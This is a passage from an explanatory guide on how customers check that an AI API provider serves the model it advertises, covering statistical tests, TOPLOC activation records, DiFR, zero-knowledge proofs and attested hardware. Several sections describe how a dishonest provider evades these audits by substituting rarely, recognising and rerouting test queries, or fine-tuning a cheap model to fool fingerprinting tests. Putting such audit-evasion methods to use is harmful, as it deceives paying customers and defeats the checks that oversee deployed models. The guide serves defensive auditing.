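To test whether chance could explain this, the hospital considers all 35 ways of splitting the eight answers into two groups of four. Only the original split gives a D as high as 3, so the p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. A hospital that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would conclude that the two models differ.

The number of answers needed depends on how small a difference the customer wants to detect. For a simple percentage, such as accuracy on a set of questions, there is a standard formula. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, each side needs about

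n = 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% takes about 390 questions, and detecting a drop from 80% to 75% takes about 1,460. No equally simple formula exists for D, so the customer can run the test on deliberately altered copies of the model and increase the number of answers until the test catches enough of them.

Gao and colleagues did this with quantized and watermarked models. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. It detected every swap between unrelated models. It was less reliable within the Llama family, where it distinguished the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-weight version 75% of the time. This weakness matters because a dishonest host would save a lot of money by serving the smaller version in place of the larger one.

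The survey of commercial hosts used a lower false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, 31 honest services would produce about 0.3 false alarms on average, so chance does not explain the 11 failures. Testing one service on one task cost less than $1.

### Rare substitution and recognised tests

A provider can make substitution much harder to detect by doing it only occasionally, for example when its servers are busy. An audit run when the servers are quiet may then miss it altogether. If the provider swaps a fraction ε of the answers, the distance between the two distributions is multiplied by ε, and D, which is a squared distance, is multiplied by ε². When the provider swaps one answer in ten, the expected value of D falls to 1% of what it would be for a complete swap, so an audit that would otherwise take 250 answers takes about 25,000.

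A provider that recognises test queries, whether sensitive samples or fingerprint questions, can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. LLMmap is easy to fool this way because its questions are fixed and some are directly about the model's identity. Customers can make tests harder to recognise by reusing their own past requests and spreading them over normal working hours.

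Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, trained a small classifier to recognise LLMmap's questions and sent only those to the stronger model. LLMmap then accepted the service as the stronger model in 70% of checks for two model families and 35% for a third. This method helped little against tests that used ordinary conversation.

### Fingerprint spoofing

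That June 2026 study focuses on a provider that trains the cheap model to pass as the expensive one. The provider knows what kind of questions the auditor asks and how the auditor judges the answers, but not the exact questions. It first fine-tunes the cheap model on the expensive model's answers to similar questions. It then generates several answers to each question, picks the most convincing one using its own imitation of the auditor's test, and trains the cheap model on that answer too. The training changes only a small set of added weights, which keeps the cost low.

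Zhang, Li and Wang tried this against LLMmap, a classifier trained to tell the two models' writing apart, and Gao and colleagues' test. The table shows how often each test accepted the cheap model as the expensive one, before and after the training. The last column compares the models' scores on school mathematics problems.

| Cheap model posing as expensive one | LLMmap | Writing classifier | Gao and colleagues' test | Mathematics, trained cheap model and real expensive one |
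|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, 2B as 7B | 12% → 95% | 7% → 59% | 7% → 23% | 9% and 50% |
| Qwen2, 1.5B as 7B | 4% → 76% | 7% → 71% | 33% → 40% | 56% and 73% |
| Phi-3, 3.8B as 14B | 6% → 80% | 29% → 64% | 43% → 60% | 78% and 86% |

These figures make the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, because each is the best result from six differently trained versions. A real provider would need one model that passes every test. When Zhang, Li and Wang combined the training for all three tests, LLMmap still accepted the models 77% to 86% of the time, but Gao and colleagues' test accepted the Qwen2 model only 27% of the time, less often than before any training.

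That test also used only ten answers to a single prompt. It accepted Phi-3 43% of the time before the imitation training, so the small sample, rather than successful imitation, explains much of the 60% acceptance rate afterward.

Zhang, Li and Wang's mathematical analysis suggests using more varied questions and a stronger model to judge the answers, since a small set of added weights can imitate a larger model only on a narrow range of inputs. They do not test a new defence. Larger samples also help. Zhang, Li and Wang write that the two-sample test detected every trained model when it had 1,000 answers, 20 for each of 50 prompts, but they also report an average p-value of 0.086 for the combined Phi-3 model at that size, which would not count as a detection at the 5% level.

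A simpler defence may be to test the model on mathematics problems. The training copied the larger models' style but, judging by the mathematics scores, added almost nothing to the smaller models' ability. By the formula above, about 20 problems should be enough to expose the fake Gemma, but the fake Phi-3 would take about 550. The customer would have to write new problems, because a provider could recognise a public benchmark and pass those questions to the real model.

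### Activation logs

Statistical tests evaluate a provider's answers as a group. If the provider keeps a record of how it produced each answer, someone else can check the answers one at a time.

*TOPLOC*, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), describes a compact record of this kind. As the model generates text, the provider keeps the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer for every 32 tokens. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all of them. For instance, if the two largest values were 5 at position 2 and 9 at position 4, the line y = 2x + 1 would pass through both, and the provider would store only the coefficients 2 and 1.

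The checker runs the same model on the prompt and the finished answer, finds the largest values and compares them with the polynomial. Values of 5.0 and 8.9 would pass, because computers running the same model can round differently. A smaller or more heavily quantized model would usually give values much further off. Checking is much faster than generating the answer, because the checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once.

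For Llama 3.1 8B, the record takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full hidden values. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

However, the record shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it generated the text. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model, then run the right model over the finished text to produce a valid record. This costs less than generating the answer with the right model.

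In *DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) check the provider's model by having the provider and the checker use the same random numbers to choose tokens. If the provider is running the right model, both should pick the same tokens except in a few near ties. Text from a cheaper model would contain many tokens that the right model would not have picked. With about 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999). This version doesn't require the provider to store any hidden values.

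Both methods require the checker to have the weights. An open model's weights are public, but the owner of a closed model would have to do the checking itself or trust an auditor with a copy.

Checking individual answers is also much better than comparing distributions at catching rare substitution. If the provider uses a different model for 10% of its answers, a checker who later picks 44 answers at random has a 99% chance of catching at least one substitution. The provider must hand over its records before it learns which answers the checker will pick.

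### Zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets the customer check an answer without having the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the customer's input.

The proof checks large multiplications much as Slalom does, by testing a random combination of the results. The customer doesn't know the weights, so the provider must also prove that the numbers in this test come from the committed weights. The provider masks these numbers so that the customer learns nothing else. The proof checks steps such as GELU against a table of permitted inputs and outputs. Its arithmetic uses whole numbers, so the provider must first convert the model, which can slightly change its answers.

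Producing the proof is the slow part. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, a small image network. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported a proof for a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) took under 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has about 124 million weights. At 15 minutes each, proving the 44 randomly chosen answers from the example above would take 11 hours. Proofs this slow might be acceptable for an occasional audit, but not for every reply.

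Attested hardware is much faster. If the signed report includes a hash of the weights, the customer can tell which model is running, unless someone has stolen the signing key, as in the TEE.fail attack.

| Evidence | Whom the customer must trust | Cost for a named model or size | Do the weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Whoever runs the reference copy | Under $1 per task for Llama 3 70B | Yes, if the owner runs the reference |
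| TOPLOC record | The checker | Llama 3.1 8B: 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus a fast rerun | Not from the checker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whoever links the commitment to the advertised model | 13 billion weights: up to 15 minutes per proof | Yes |
| Attested hardware | Chip makers, the software's author and whoever controls the building | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights): 1.5% to 14% slower | Yes, if the hardware holds |

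The owner of a closed model could still commit to a small model and sell it under the name of a larger one. The proofs and hardware reports would be valid, because they show only that the provider used the committed weights. An independent auditor could evaluate the committed model once and publish the results. Later proofs would then show that customers were getting the model the auditor had tested.
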